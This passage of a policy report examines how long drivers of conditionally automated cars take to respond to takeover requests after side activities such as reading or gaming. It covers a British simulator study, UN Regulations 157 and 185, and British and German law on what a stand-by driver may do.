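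The significance tests behind it are too lenient, however. The published statistics imply that the congestion model used 2,303 observations, although the 87 participants made only 696 drives in the two scenarios combined. Since 2,303 is exactly seven times 329, and the researchers tracked gaze in seven areas, they probably entered each of 329 drives seven times. A rough correction is to multiply the standard errors by the square root of seven, about 2.6. The delay after Tetris then remains clearly significant and the delay after the film barely so, but the small advantage reported for drinking water is no longer significant. The model of who put their activity away has the same problem, but the gap between phones and magazines there is wide enough to remain significant.

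The roadworks results are much harder to use. Timing started 75 metres before the gantry, when most participants had already been driving for well over 10 seconds, and stopped when they had slowed to 60 mph. Average times ranged from 2.6 to 4.7 seconds at Loughborough and from 14.4 to 19.0 seconds at UCL. A gap that large probably comes from the simulators or the way each site recorded the data. The researchers write that several activities delayed drivers in this scenario, but their model's figures for those activities are negative, which means drivers slowed down sooner after them than after doing nothing.

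No activity had a significant effect on whether the car left its lane. When drivers had been doing nothing beforehand, they left the lane in 46 per cent of congestion drives and 57 per cent of roadworks drives at UCL, compared with 13 and 21 per cent at Loughborough. Some UCL participants complained that the steering felt too light or too stiff. The researchers did not record how people drove before using any automation, so they cannot separate poor awareness from trouble with an unfamiliar car.

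Most participants used the mirrors very little. From the request to the end of manual driving, participants at both sites looked at the rear-view mirror for an average of a quarter of a second and at the right-hand mirror for about a third of a second. They looked at the road for more than 20 seconds. Five people never looked in a mirror on any drive. According to *Safety Management*, almost all 87 participants failed to check their mirrors before taking control, but the published looking times combine glances from before and after the takeover.

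People looked at each mirror for about 0.14 seconds longer after reading a magazine than after watching the film, a statistically significant but very small difference. Even after doing nothing, they looked at the two mirrors for well under a second in total, so banning side activities would not have made them check properly. They also had little reason to check in the simulation, since they could stay in the left-hand lane and no other vehicle overtook or changed lanes.

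None of these measures captures situational awareness directly, although it was the subject of the study. Participants rated their own awareness after each drive, and the ratings did not differ significantly between activities. The researchers also measured how fast pupils changed size, and took slower change as a sign that a driver was less engaged. But they divided the change by the time the driver took to reach the target speed, so a driver who took longer would score lower even if her pupils had changed just as much.

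### Short drives and hesitant readers

The vague instructions affected the results. The researchers did not stress that a user-in-charge has no duty to watch the road, and some participants seem to have thought they should watch it. Magazine readers often looked up, and some only flicked through the pictures. Their takeovers may therefore reflect attention split between reading and monitoring, which is easier to recover from than being absorbed in an article. People who chose a TED talk as their film also tended to look around and just listen.

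The drives in the 2025 study were also short, and drivers expected the requests, as in many earlier experiments. In *A Longitudinal Simulator Study to Explore Drivers' Behaviour*, Large, Burnett and colleagues had 49 drivers make a commute-style journey on five consecutive days. According to the 2025 study, those drivers brought their own belongings, soon became absorbed in them, changed their seating position and used the steering wheel as a support. They then had to stop what they were doing when an unplanned request came. The 2025 study included only short drives and planned requests, so its times may be too long for an emergency and too short for a driver who has spent an hour on her laptop.

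The researchers excluded anyone who needed glasses, because participants had to wear the eye tracker. The study therefore left out the many older drivers who would have to swap reading glasses for distance glasses before they could take over safely. The researchers also excluded people with speeding fines.

### What the study can contribute to a list

Of the six activities, drinking water has the strongest case for being permitted. Participants at UCL took over as quickly after drinking as after doing nothing, probably because the cup was usually in its holder when the request came. The case for eating is weaker. Takeovers were slower after the popcorn task, and some participants drove with the bag in their lap. It held only cotton balls, but hot food might cause harm there. Participants also said the task was harder than real eating, so the result could overstate or understate the effect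 of real eating.

The study gives reasonable grounds for keeping handheld games off the list. Drivers playing Tetris were the slowest to take over on average, most players at UCL left the game running, and drivers then took longer to get up to speed. The study shows that people reading the magazine will usually put it down without being told to, but not that 10 seconds is enough for them to do so and understand the traffic. Because the study had only 87 participants and no hazards, a lack of significant differences can't establish that an activity is safe.

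The problem with the film was that the phone kept playing after the takeover request, so the result doesn't show that drivers shouldn't watch films. The researchers chose a phone rather than the car's own screen because UN rules require the built-in screen to stop showing a film when the car issues a takeover request. They suggest testing built-in screens in future, since drivers may still need time to shift their attention from the film to the road. The government is already inclined to distinguish between the two. In *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025), the Department for Transport keeps the ban on mobile phones but allows built-in screens, and asks for evidence on other activities and on the length of the time budget.

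The participants themselves would have drawn up a different list. Afterwards, about two-thirds wanted to ban the handheld game and 56 per cent the puzzle. At UCL, more of them would have banned the magazine (48 per cent) than the film on the phone (34 per cent), although they put the magazine down more reliably than anything else and usually left the film playing.

A rule could also specify how an activity has to end. For example, a rule that permits reading could require the driver to put the magazine on the passenger seat and check the mirrors before touching the wheel. The researchers call for explicit guidance of this kind and cite an experiment on training by Shaw and colleagues (2020). After a notice to prepare to drive, people who had practised a short routine of checking, assessing and taking over spent 1.8 seconds glancing back at what they had been doing. Those who had only read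 a manual spent 11.2 seconds, which is longer than the whole time budget under the UN rules.

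## United Nations rules for cars that may ask the driver to take over

The 10-second limit the British researchers used comes from UN Regulation No. 157, the first international regulation for cars that do all the driving while a person stands by. It covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer the car within its lane and control its speed "without the need for further driver input". The original version, *UN Regulation No 157* (2021), took effect on 22 January 2021 and allowed speeds up to 60 km/h, which made such systems useful mainly in traffic jams. The amended version, *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), raised the maximum speed to 130 km/h.

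A driver can activate the system only on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists, with a physical barrier between opposing traffic. Above 60 km/h, the car must be able to change lanes by itself during an emergency stop, so that it has some chance of reaching the hard shoulder.

The regulation applies to manufacturers. Before selling a model, a manufacturer must show a national approval authority, and the technical service that does the authority's testing, that the car meets the requirements. Other countries that apply the regulation then accept the approval. The regulation does not list the activities permitted to a driver. Of the four kinds of rule in the first section, it uses the two that work through the car, which are limits built into the machine and availability monitoring.

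### Checking that the driver can respond

The car must check that the driver is in the driving seat, has her belt fastened and is available to take over. If she leaves the seat for more than one second or unbuckles the belt, the car must issue a takeover request, which the regulation calls a "transition demand".

The regulation deems the driver unavailable unless at least two criteria have each shown her to be available within the last 30 seconds. Its examples are "eye blinking, eye closure, conscious head or body movement" and the use of a control that only the driver can operate. The manufacturer chooses the criteria and must justify them with documented evidence. When fewer than two criteria are met, the car must immediately give a distinctive warning. If the driver does nothing for 15 seconds, the car must issue a takeover request.

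A driver reading a magazine or playing Tetris on a phone will pass this test, since she blinks and moves her head and arms. The test can pick out someone who is asleep or unconscious, but it doesn't distinguish activities that delay a takeover by a few tenths of a second from those that delay it by more than a second. The regulation also requires the driver to be in "an appropriate driving position" without defining one. An authority could reasonably decide that sitting too far back to reach the pedals, as in the test-track experiment, does not qualify.

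Suppose a driver falls asleep just after two criteria have shown her to be available, and the manufacturer has used the longest intervals the regulation allows. The car may take 30 seconds to classify her as unavailable, another 15 to issue the takeover request and at least 10 more to begin stopping. At 130 km/h, it covers almost 2 kilometres in those 55 seconds. The car is still driving itself competently, so she is in far less danger than a driver asleep in a car that needs constant monitoring. But she may well have to take over during that time, and she will be asleep when the request comes.

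### A takeover request, second by second

The table shows what the car must do when the driver does not respond. The distances assume a steady 130 km/h until the car starts to stop, although it may slow down earlier.

| Time since the request began | What the car does | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Gives a visual warning together with a sound, a vibration or both; suspends films and other activities on its built-in displays; keeps driving | 0 m |
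| 4 seconds at the latest | Escalates the warning, which must now include something the driver can feel, unless the car is stationary | 144 m |
| 10 seconds at the earliest | Switches on the hazard lights and begins the stopping manoeuvre | 361 m |
| About 19 seconds | Comes to a standstill, if it started braking at 10 seconds and braked at 4 m/s² | 524 m |

The regulation calls the stopping manoeuvre a "minimum risk manoeuvre". The car should aim to brake no harder than 4 m/s², below the 5 m/s² at which braking counts as an emergency, though it may briefly brake harder to rouse the driver. It has to stop wherever the risk is lowest, which might be the hard shoulder, the slowest lane or the lane it is already in. It normally may not start changing lanes in the first three seconds. Once it has stopped, the system switches off, the hazard lights stay on, and the car cannot move away without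 manual input. The driver must restart the engine before using the system again.

The driver can take over before the car stops by gripping the steering wheel in response to the request, provided the car confirms that she is attentive. The regulation counts her as attentive if she is looking mainly at the road ahead, she is looking at the rear-view mirrors, or her head movements are "primarily directed towards the driving task". She can also take over by steering, braking or accelerating while holding the wheel. The effort needed to override the steering depends partly on whether the car detects that she is attentive.

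This is stricter than the procedure at UCL, where pressing a pedal was enough. It is still easy to satisfy, because a driver who ignores her mirrors will pass as long as she faces the road. A useful restriction bars the car from automatically switching to a lesser system that keeps steering or controlling speed when the lane keeping system switches off after the takeover. The driver therefore has no reason to wonder whether the car is still doing part of the driving.

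### What happens to a driver who is late

The stopping manoeuvre may begin "earliest 10 s after the start of the transition demand". The regulation sets no latest time, so a manufacturer can give drivers longer if the car can drive safely in the meantime. After a severe failure of the car or the system, such as a loss of power, the manoeuvre may begin immediately.

The system is also supposed to prevent crashes without relying on the driver. It must be able to stop for a stationary vehicle or a blocked lane from any speed at which it operates, and it must brake as hard as necessary if a collision is imminent. If the magazine reader in the first section's example took over too late to steer round the crash, a car that complied with Regulation 157 would have to stop by itself before reaching it, and her delay would leave the car stationary on a motorway.

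If the system knows about an event in advance, such as the motorway exit on its route, it must ask the driver to take over early enough for the car to stop before it gets there, even if the driver never responds. From 130 km/h, that takes at least 524 metres, with 361 for the 10 seconds and 163 for braking. If the system could not foresee the event, such as a load falling from a lorry, the regulation only requires it to ask as soon as the car detects the event.

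A late driver can still take over while the car is braking, so she has about 19 seconds before it stops from 130 km/h, and about 14 from 60 km/h. On the illustrative curve in the second section, only about one driver in 5,000 takes longer than 19 seconds, or one in 600 if every driver is holding a telephone, far fewer than take longer than 10. These figures come from the far end of an assumed distribution and leave out anyone who is asleep or ill, but they suggest that most late drivers would take over while the car was slowing down in traffic with its hazard lights on. No experiment described so far has tested how well people do that, and it may be harder than taking over at a steady speed because faster vehicles are coming up behind.

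### The car's screen and the driver's phone

Only one requirement in the regulation mentions side activities. Any activity other than driving that becomes available on the car's own displays when the system is active must stop automatically as soon as the car issues a takeover request or the system switches off, whichever comes first. Germany's vehicle authority approved Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot under the regulation in December 2021, for speeds of up to 60 km/h. Drive Pilot unlocks functions on the central display that are otherwise unavailable while the car is moving, and locks them again when the driver has to drive.

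When the car requests a takeover, it turns off any film on its built-in screen, whereas most film watchers in the British study did not put away what they were watching. Regulation 157 cannot require the same of a phone, because the phone is not part of the vehicle that the authority approves. A technical service can start a film on the dashboard, trigger a request and check whether the picture disappears, but it cannot test every device a driver might bring along, and the manufacturer does not control those devices.

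This creates an odd incentive, because only makers that offer films on the dashboard are obliged to stop them. Customers of a maker that offers none may be more likely to watch on their phones. The requirement that manufacturers guard against "reasonably foreseeable misuse by the driver" might also cover phones. Where the law or the car's manual forbids handheld phones, an authority could perhaps ask what the maker has done to detect them, though the regulation doesn't spell this out.

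Its introduction says that the screen requirement is "without prejudice to driver behaviour rules". Even if the car lets a driver watch a film, she may do so only if the traffic law of the country she is in allows it.

### Who makes rules for drivers

Two UN bodies cover this subject. The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29) writes rules for vehicles, including Regulation 157. The Global Forum for Road Traffic Safety (WP.1) deals with how people behave on the road and is responsible for the road traffic conventions of 1949 and 1968. The 1968 convention requires every vehicle to have a driver, but according to *Automated Driving Roles*, an online glossary of legal terms, this requirement now counts as met while a compliant automated system is driving. National law determines what the person in the driving seat may do during that time.

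The division matters most when a driver defeats the car's checks. WP.29 can require a sensor that detects hands on the wheel, but it has no power over a driver who hangs a weight on the wheel to imitate them. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, a speaker at a 2020 meeting suggested that WP.1 consider banning such devices and defining drivers' obligations to use automated systems correctly.

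By then WP.1 had been working on side activities for some time. According to GlobalAutoRegs, WP.1's secretary told WP.29 to expect a paper on activities other than driving, at Level 3 and above, in March 2019. The paper became a draft resolution, and the July 2021 version had nine sponsors: Canada, Finland, France, Germany, Japan, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom. WP.1 adopted the resolution in September 2022.

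*United Nations Automated Vehicles group adopts new road traffic rules*, an account by CLEPA, the European association of car-parts suppliers, describes the rules as a reference on when activities other than driving may be allowed. They cover activities that involve the car's own interface, monitoring of the driver's availability, management of the driver's attention, and driver education and testing. They also cover takeover requests, which should be made when appropriate, effectively and "with sufficient lead time".

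These are much the same subjects as in Regulation 157, but the resolution advises governments, manufacturers and drivers without binding them. A driver cannot be fined for breaching it, and a country can still allow films and ban laptops, or the reverse. The resolution also does not specify how many seconds count as "sufficient lead time" for each activity, which the driving experiments were trying to determine.

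Car manufacturers joined the debate early, giving a presentation on non-driving activities to a joint session of traffic and vehicle regulators. Their clearest public request came in March 2026, when OICA, their international organisation, welcomed the new draft vehicle rules but stressed the need for further harmonisation of how people use automated driving technology, as GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports. Manufacturers have a commercial reason to want this. One approval can cover a car in many countries, but if each country has its own rules for the driver, the maker may need a different manual, and perhaps different screen settings, for each.

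The FIA, the international federation of motoring clubs, argues in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) that the role of the person who has to take over must be "transparent and harmonised across regulatory frameworks". It also warns regulators not to underestimate the demands on that person or shift responsibility to users while the system is driving.

### The regulations of June 2026

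Regulation 157 covers one kind of system on one kind of road. In June 2026, WP.29 voted for UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26, which are much broader and cover automated driving systems in general. Regulation 185 applies to cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles. It isn't limited to motorways, and it covers vehicles with nobody at the controls as well as those with a person standing by.

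The rules are in two texts because they fall under two treaties. Regulation 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement, under which authorities approve vehicles before sale and recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation 26 belongs to a 1998 agreement, whose members include the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. The global regulation has no direct legal effect. According to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, each member is expected to start the process of putting all or part of it into national law, and a member that finds it cannot do so must tell WP.29 why.

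Regulation 185 is not yet in force. In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, UN News expected it to take effect about a month after the vote, but the treaty procedure takes longer. On 30 July 2026 the United Nations (2026) formally notified the parties to the 1958 agreement of the regulation, which it still called a draft. Unless more than one-fifth of them object within six months, the regulation will count as adopted and enter into force at the end of that period, around 30 January 2027. Individual countries can also opt out or postpone applying it.

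GlobalAutoRegs reports that China's own mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, published on the same day as the UN notice, will apply to new types of vehicle from July 2027 and to all types from July 2028. Like the UN rules, it requires a Level 3 car to perform a stopping manoeuvre if the person fails to take over. China's representative had told the UN working group that the national rules would build on the global draft but be more detailed.

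The two UN texts call the person who stands by to drive the "fallback user". *Automated Driving Roles* summarises the definition as a person inside the vehicle whose role is to take over the driving after the system signals that she must. The fallback user therefore can't be remote, such as an employee in a control room who watches several cars at once. The driver of a car approved under *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) must keep watching and never stops being responsible for the driving, so these cars have no fallback user.

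Regulation 157 sets many time limits that a technical service can check with a stopwatch. Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told WP.29 that the new 2026 regulations depend less on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria" and more on the manufacturer's safety management, monitoring after sale, and a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough.

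This could be an improvement for side activities. A fixed minimum of 10 seconds is the same whether the driver is holding a cup of water or a laptop. Under BSI's *Fallback user* (2023), a definition from the British standards body, the user is instead expected to respond "within a time span appropriate for the defined non-driving related activities". On that approach, a maker who wants to let customers use laptops would have to show that the car gives laptop users enough notice. A safety case is a natural place for that evidence.

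The drawback is that outsiders will find it harder to tell what a car has to do. Anyone can look up the 4-second and 10-second limits in Regulation 157, but the reasoning in a safety case is mostly seen only by the manufacturer and the authority. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), representing American manufacturers, supported the global regulation but objected that some of its requirements, such as driving at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver", cannot be measured objectively, as American safety standards require. The test of whether a fallback user is ready to drive may have the same problem.

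### When a user is "suitably engaged"

The 2026 rules require the user to be "suitably engaged" before an automated system hands over control. She must be correctly seated, able to take over and touching the steering control before the handover is complete. She must also be looking at the part of the scene that matters for driving.

The drafters argued about that last condition until shortly before the vote. The draft required the user to look at "a driving task relevant area", so a glance at any single relevant place might have been enough. In the spring of 2026 the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety campaign group, joined Canada, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom in proposing to change "a" to "the", and the drafting group agreed. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary of the explanation that went with the proposal, there is one relevant area, made up of seven zones: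 the windscreen, the two side windows, the three mirrors and the instrument display. A user may need to have looked at one zone or several, depending on the system and the situation.

That leaves plenty of room for interpretation. If one zone is enough, a user could qualify by looking at the speedometer. Much will depend on a separate guidance document, which can explain the requirements but not add to them. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), WP.29 may adopt the guidance in March 2027, about two months after Regulation 185 is due to enter into force.

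### The October 2026 proposals

Several governments sought changes before the regulation took effect. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and ETSC submitted amendments to both texts for the drafting group's meeting in Sydney on 6–9 October 2026. GlobalAutoRegs summarises the amendments. Most concern the handover, which the regulations call the "deactivation procedure".

One amendment would require the car, at the start of the handover, to stop any activity that it provides or enables and that the user may do only because the system is driving. A film would stop, while music and navigation, which drivers may use anyway, could continue. Regulation 157 has required much the same of built-in displays since 2021. These countries' request to add the requirement suggests that the newer and broader regulation contains no equally explicit one, although a manufacturer could still include the function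 in its safety case. The amendment applies only to activities "provided or enabled by the ADS vehicle" (ADS stands for automated driving system), so, like the older rule, it would not affect a magazine or a film on the user's own phone.

A second amendment says that an advance notice to prepare does not count as the start of the handover. Such notices can help, at least if drivers have practised what to do after one. But under the two amendments together, the car does not have to stop the film until the handover starts, so a user could keep watching through the whole notice, until the actual request to take over. A manufacturer could avoid this by pausing the film at the notice, perhaps with an explanation on the screen.

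The remaining proposals deal with users who respond badly or not at all:

- If the user is still not suitably engaged when the time runs out, the car would have to end the handover and bring itself to a safer state, normally a stop. If the user had started the handover, it could go back to driving itself instead. In both cases it would have to tell the user why.
- The car would give up control gradually as the user took over, and could take it back if the driving became unsafe.
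- Warnings would use more than one sense and continue until the handover ended. If the system had requested the handover and the user was slow to re-engage, they would also escalate.
- If there was too little time for a handover, the car would go straight to its fallback without requesting one.

The proposal's gradual transfer would have helped the student on the test track who took control before moving the seat back into position. The car would have kept helping until the student was actually controlling it, whereas under Regulation 157 the student's grip and gaze could have been enough to switch the system off.

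The same countries would also change the definition of "suitably engaged". Users would no longer need to touch the steering wheel but would have to be physically positioned to operate the controls. Their gaze could cover several relevant areas rather than one, and they would need to have "demonstrated an appropriate response" to the transfer. A driver can pass checks on gaze and grip without meaning to act, so requiring a response comes closer to testing whether the person intends to drive. Someone will still have to define an appropriate response, and a user who presses a button on request may be no readier to drive than one who rests a hand on the wheel.

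The drafting group has not adopted any of these amendments. Its records of the Sydney meeting contain the proposals and a plan for its next phase of work, but no decision on the proposals. Its next session is in The Hague in December. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the group expects at least two rounds of amendments, with intermediate drafts due by January 2028 and final drafts by January 2029. WP.29 then has to vote, and the six-month period for objections follows. Unless the group finishes before these deadlines, manufacturers will be able to get approval under the June 2026 text for at least a year, and probably longer, before an explicit duty to stop the film takes effect.

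## British and German law on what a stand-by driver may do

The UN rules leave each country to decide what people may do in the driving seat while the car drives itself. Britain and Germany both let them turn away from the road. The two countries differ on whether a driver must notice trouble that the car has not warned her about, which affects whether she can read a magazine or wear headphones.

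### The user-in-charge

British policy largely follows *Automated Vehicles* (2022), a report by the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, two public bodies that advise on law reform. The commissions say they received 404 written responses across their three consultations.

The Law Commissions proposed that the law should stop treating a person as the driver once she switches on a self-driving feature. She would become the user-in-charge, and prosecutors could not charge her with speeding, careless driving or running a red light because of something the car did. The company behind the car would answer to a regulator instead. The Commissions argued that people either pay attention or they don't, so it would be unfair to let someone look away and then blame her for what she misses.

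A feature counts as self-driving only if it can drive safely and legally when nobody is monitoring the road, the car or the way it drives. It may still ask the user to take over, provided the requests reach more than one of her senses and leave her enough time to regain situational awareness. If she doesn't respond, the car must reduce the danger, at least by making a controlled stop in its lane with its hazard lights flashing.

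This test falls between SAE Levels 3 and 4. It is stricter than Level 3 because the user-in-charge need not respond to a mechanical failure without a request, and looser than Level 4 because the car may depend on her to respond to a request.

The Law Commissions expected each company to justify its own figure for how many seconds are enough, and treated the UN minimum of 10 as a floor for motorway lane keeping. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT, told them that the figure should depend on what users may typically do, such as eating, texting or watching a film. On that view, a government cannot set the time before deciding which activities to permit, because users need more time if they are doing something that takes longer to break off.

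### Phones, screens and sleep

Since a user-in-charge is not responsible for the driving, the Law Commissions thought she should be free to do other things as long as she can answer a request. In Recommendation 3, they asked regulators to write guidance on these activities and put it in the Highway Code, the official guide to British road rules. The guidance might, for example, list acceptable and unacceptable activities separately. They wanted a standard list for each type of feature, because separate lists from every manufacturer would confuse people.

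The Highway Code is a fairly weak way to control this. Courts take it into account, but ignoring it is not in itself an offence, and in a 2019 poll a third of motorists said they had not read it since their driving test. The Law Commissions therefore wanted criminal offences for the activities that worried consultees most. Recommendation 4 would make it an offence for a user-in-charge to use a handheld device, sleep, or sit where she can see a screen that does not switch off when the car issues a request. The Commissions meant these bans as a cautious start, which ministers could later relax without a new Act of Parliament.

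The government had already asked TRL, the transport research laboratory, which activities were safe with an automated lane keeping system. *Safe performance of other activities in conditionally automated vehicles* (Kinnear, Stuttard and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 40 papers and found no clear evidence for a list of safe activities. It suggested that the government consider permitting only what drivers can do through the car's built-in screen. The car can interrupt such an activity as soon as it needs the driver. A camera near the screen can also confirm that she is awake and looking at it, which is much harder if she is looking down at her lap.

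Kinnear and colleagues also rated how much different activities might demand of a driver. The last column of the table adds how the rules Britain adopted in 2022 treat each activity.

| Activity | Mental demand | Visual demand | Manual demand | British rules of 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texting on a handheld phone | High | High | High | Banned |
| Watching a video on the built-in screen | Medium | High | Low | Allowed |
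| Playing a game on the built-in screen | High | Medium | Medium | Allowed |
| Browsing on the built-in screen | Medium | Medium | Medium | Allowed |
| Reading a book, newspaper or magazine | Medium | High | High | No specific rule |
| Eating or smoking | Low | Medium | High | No specific rule |

In the ratings, which are examples based on judgement rather than measurement, reading on paper is almost as demanding as texting. Kinnear and colleagues thought that any activity the car cannot interrupt carries a risk, and that there was too little evidence to assess reading. If the government had followed their suggestion in full, it would have ruled out magazines as well as phones.

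Their review also shows that a phone ban may be unpopular. In the five-day simulator study, where commuters could do what they liked, 80 per cent used a smartphone at some point and 25 per cent read something on paper. One participant slept on the Wednesday and two on the Friday, which gives some support to a rule against sleeping.

Kinnear and colleagues assessed a system limited to 60 km/h. They wrote that at 70 mph (about 113 km/h), safe activities might be limited to brief use of the centre console or voice-controlled listening tasks. The UN has since raised its speed limit for such systems to 130 km/h, but the British rules on activities are the same at every speed, apart from a general instruction to follow the manufacturer's guidance.

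### What the Highway Code now tells drivers

In April 2021 the government consulted on a new Highway Code section about self-driving cars. The Department for Transport's *Rules on the safe use of automated vehicles* (2022) reports 59 replies, 41 of them from organisations. Most respondents wanted more detail about what drivers could and couldn't do. Some asked about phones and tablets, and several asked whether the seat had to stay upright. Several objected to the sentence "you do not have to pay attention", because they feared drivers would be too distracted to take back control.

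The department dropped that sentence, but the new text has much the same meaning. While the car drives itself, the driver may turn her attention away from the road and look at anything on the built-in screen. She must not use a handheld phone, and must "always be able and ready to take control" when the car prompts her. For example, she should stay awake and in the driving seat.

Respondents who had asked for a list therefore got one permission, one ban and two examples. The text does not answer the question about the seat, although the student on the German test track could not reach the accelerator because the seat was in the wrong position. The advice to stay awake is also weaker than the Law Commissions' recommendation, three months earlier, to make sleeping an offence.

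Permitting screens required a change in the law. Regulation 109 of a set of vehicle regulations from 1986 forbids a driver to be in a position to see a screen showing anything unrelated to driving. The department lifted this ban for built-in screens in cars that the government has listed as self-driving, but only while the car is driving itself. It left regulation 110, the ban on handheld devices, unchanged, saying that these devices markedly affect how long drivers take to respond and may go on displaying a film or a game after the request.

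Of the six activities in the 97-person British experiment, these rules prohibit the game on a handheld phone and the film on a phone in a cradle, since a cradled phone is not a built-in screen. They leave the magazine, the puzzle, the water and the popcorn to the driver's judgement.

### Taking over by accident

Drivers can create risks by intervening as well as by responding too slowly. Several people who replied to the Law Commissions feared that a user-in-charge would take over unnecessarily or without thinking. She might look up from her magazine, see a lorry very close and turn the wheel sharply, although the car was already handling the situation. Or she might knock the wheel while reaching for a sandwich.

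The Association of British Insurers and Thatcham Research, a vehicle safety centre, had proposed an "offer and confirm" procedure, in which the car offers control and keeps driving until the user deliberately accepts. In Recommendation 5, the Law Commissions asked the government to work through the UN for safeguards against unwitting takeovers and to include them in Britain's own approval process. For example, a car could accept steering only if the user is looking at the road, and ignore movements of the wheel below a certain force. UN Regulation 157 has checks of this kind.

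Such checks can also delay a driver who is right to intervene. The Law Commissions could accept this delay more easily because they did not want safety to depend on a user spotting trouble the car had missed.

### The Automated Vehicles Act 2024

Parliament turned much of the scheme into law in the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*. Under section 1, a car must be able to travel autonomously, safely and legally in a given location and circumstances. "Autonomously" means that nobody is controlling the car, or monitoring it or its surroundings with a view to stepping in immediately.

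Under section 46, a person is the user-in-charge only while an authorised feature is on and she is in position to control the car. During that time she commits no offence arising from the way the car drives. The immunity also covers trouble the car causes just before she takes over, unless her own driving afterwards falls below the standard of a careful and competent driver "in the circumstances" and so contributes to the offence. It is unclear whether those circumstances include the fact that she was reading until a few seconds before she took over.

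A takeover request puts a time limit on the immunity. Suppose the car allows 10 seconds and the user keeps reading. If the car breaks the speed limit after 6 seconds, she has committed no offence. If it drives carelessly after 13 seconds, prosecutors can charge her, even though she has not touched the controls. She regains her immunity only if the car caused the problem by failing to meet the requirement that it deal safely with an unanswered request. The Act's sections on users-in-charge contain no separate offence of missing a request, so a user who ignores one may face no penalty if the car stops harmlessly.

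The Act does not list permitted activities. Section 49 treats the user-in-charge as the driver for all other legal purposes, so her own conduct is subject to the same laws as any driver's. She may not be drunk or use a handheld phone. If she climbs into the back, she keeps a driver's legal duties until someone else takes over or the feature switches off.

This arrangement helps explain why the law treats magazines and phones so differently. Prosecutors can charge an ordinary driver who reads at the wheel with careless driving, so Parliament never needed to ban magazines specifically. The user-in-charge is immune from careless driving charges, but using a phone is a separate offence, and she can still be charged with it. The difference therefore comes more from how lawmakers wrote the rules for ordinary cars than from evidence about which activity delays a takeover more.

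It also affects enforcement. A police officer who sees a driver holding a phone does not need to know whether the car is driving itself, because the phone is illegal either way. A film on the dashboard is legal only while the feature is on, and an officer in the next lane cannot see whether it is. To rely on her immunity in court, the driver must prove that she was the user-in-charge at the time and that no takeover period had run out. Her car's records should help, since Regulation 157 requires the car to log the time of every activation, deactivation and takeover request.

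Much of the detail is still missing. According to the Department for Transport, the authorisation rules must ensure that anyone who may legally be a user-in-charge can perceive a takeover request, as far as is reasonably practicable and with particular regard to disabled users. The car must give the user enough time to prepare and take control, and signal again when the time is up. The Act does not specify how many seconds this should be, and the department was collecting evidence on the question until 5 March 2026. ITS UK's *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026) records that the government's Statement of Safety Principles, which ministers must consider when they authorise a car, was still a draft in September 2026.

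A 2018 Act provides for a list of self-driving cars, and the 2022 permission for built-in screens depends on that list. The list, *Self-driving vehicles listed for use in Great Britain* (2022), was empty when first published and was still empty in May 2026. Before a car with UN approval can be listed, its manufacturer must also provide evidence that it has tested the system sufficiently in Great Britain and that the car can follow British traffic rules, according to the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*.

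Britain may well have driverless cars on its roads before it has a car whose driver is allowed to watch a film. The *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026) covers vehicles without a safety driver. Several companies hoped to launch driverless passenger services in London by the end of 2026, according to the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026).

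### Germany's duty to notice

Germany changed its Road Traffic Act in 2017 to permit cars that do all the driving. Section 1b lets the driver turn away from the traffic and the controls, but she must remain *wahrnehmungsbereit*, which the Law Commissions translate as "ready to perceive". She must take over when the car prompts her to, and also without a prompt if "obvious circumstances" make her realise that the conditions for using the system no longer hold.

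It is not clear what counts as obvious. When the Bundesrat, the upper house of the German parliament, considered the change, the examples included important road signs and bad weather. The Law Commissions objected that a driver who is not concentrating is unlikely to notice a sign, or to notice that the car has failed to obey it.

A burst tyre is the easiest circumstance to notice. The driver feels the car lurch whether she is reading or listening to music, so a German court could well find the burst obvious. Under SAE's description of Level 3, she should switch on the hazard lights and steer to the nearest hard shoulder. The Law Commissions thought this was too much to ask. Even fully attentive drivers often handle a burst tyre badly, usually by braking hard, and 612 people died in such incidents in the United States in 2019. In Britain, the car has to handle the burst itself or issue a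 proper request. The German duty does little to restrict side activities here, because almost nothing would stop her from noticing. Its weakness is that she has to act at once, with her hands full and without knowing what is around her.

A stand-by driver may not notice an approaching ambulance. French law requires the driver of a Level 3 car to be ready to take over immediately to let emergency vehicles through. German law is less definite, since the driver must respond to a siren only if it shows that the system can no longer be used as intended. If the car can make way for ambulances by itself, the driver may have nothing to do. The Law Commissions listed emergency vehicles among the fairly common events that early systems may be unable to handle. They said the car must detect the ambulance and prompt the user to help. If it doesn't, the company is at fault, not the user.

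British and German law differ most clearly on headphones. Suppose, with invented figures, that an ambulance is gaining on the car at 15 metres per second. A driver who hears the siren from 150 metres away has 10 seconds before the ambulance reaches her. If she is wearing headphones and hears it only at 45 metres, she has 3 seconds. Under the German duty to remain ready to perceive, she may be at fault for putting the headphones on, even if she never heard the siren. Britain has no rule against headphones and expects the car to issue a request that she can see and feel. Requiring drivers to hear would exclude deaf people. About one person in six has a hearing impairment, and all of them may drive ordinary cars.

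A duty to notice therefore rules out different activities from those that delayed takeovers in the experiments. Listening did not significantly delay takeovers in the pooled experiments, but listening through headphones is among the worst activities for a driver who has to hear sirens. Reading a magazine lets her hear sirens but keeps her from seeing road signs and fog. A driver who has to notice both signs and sirens can neither read nor wear headphones, and her job is close to constant monitoring.

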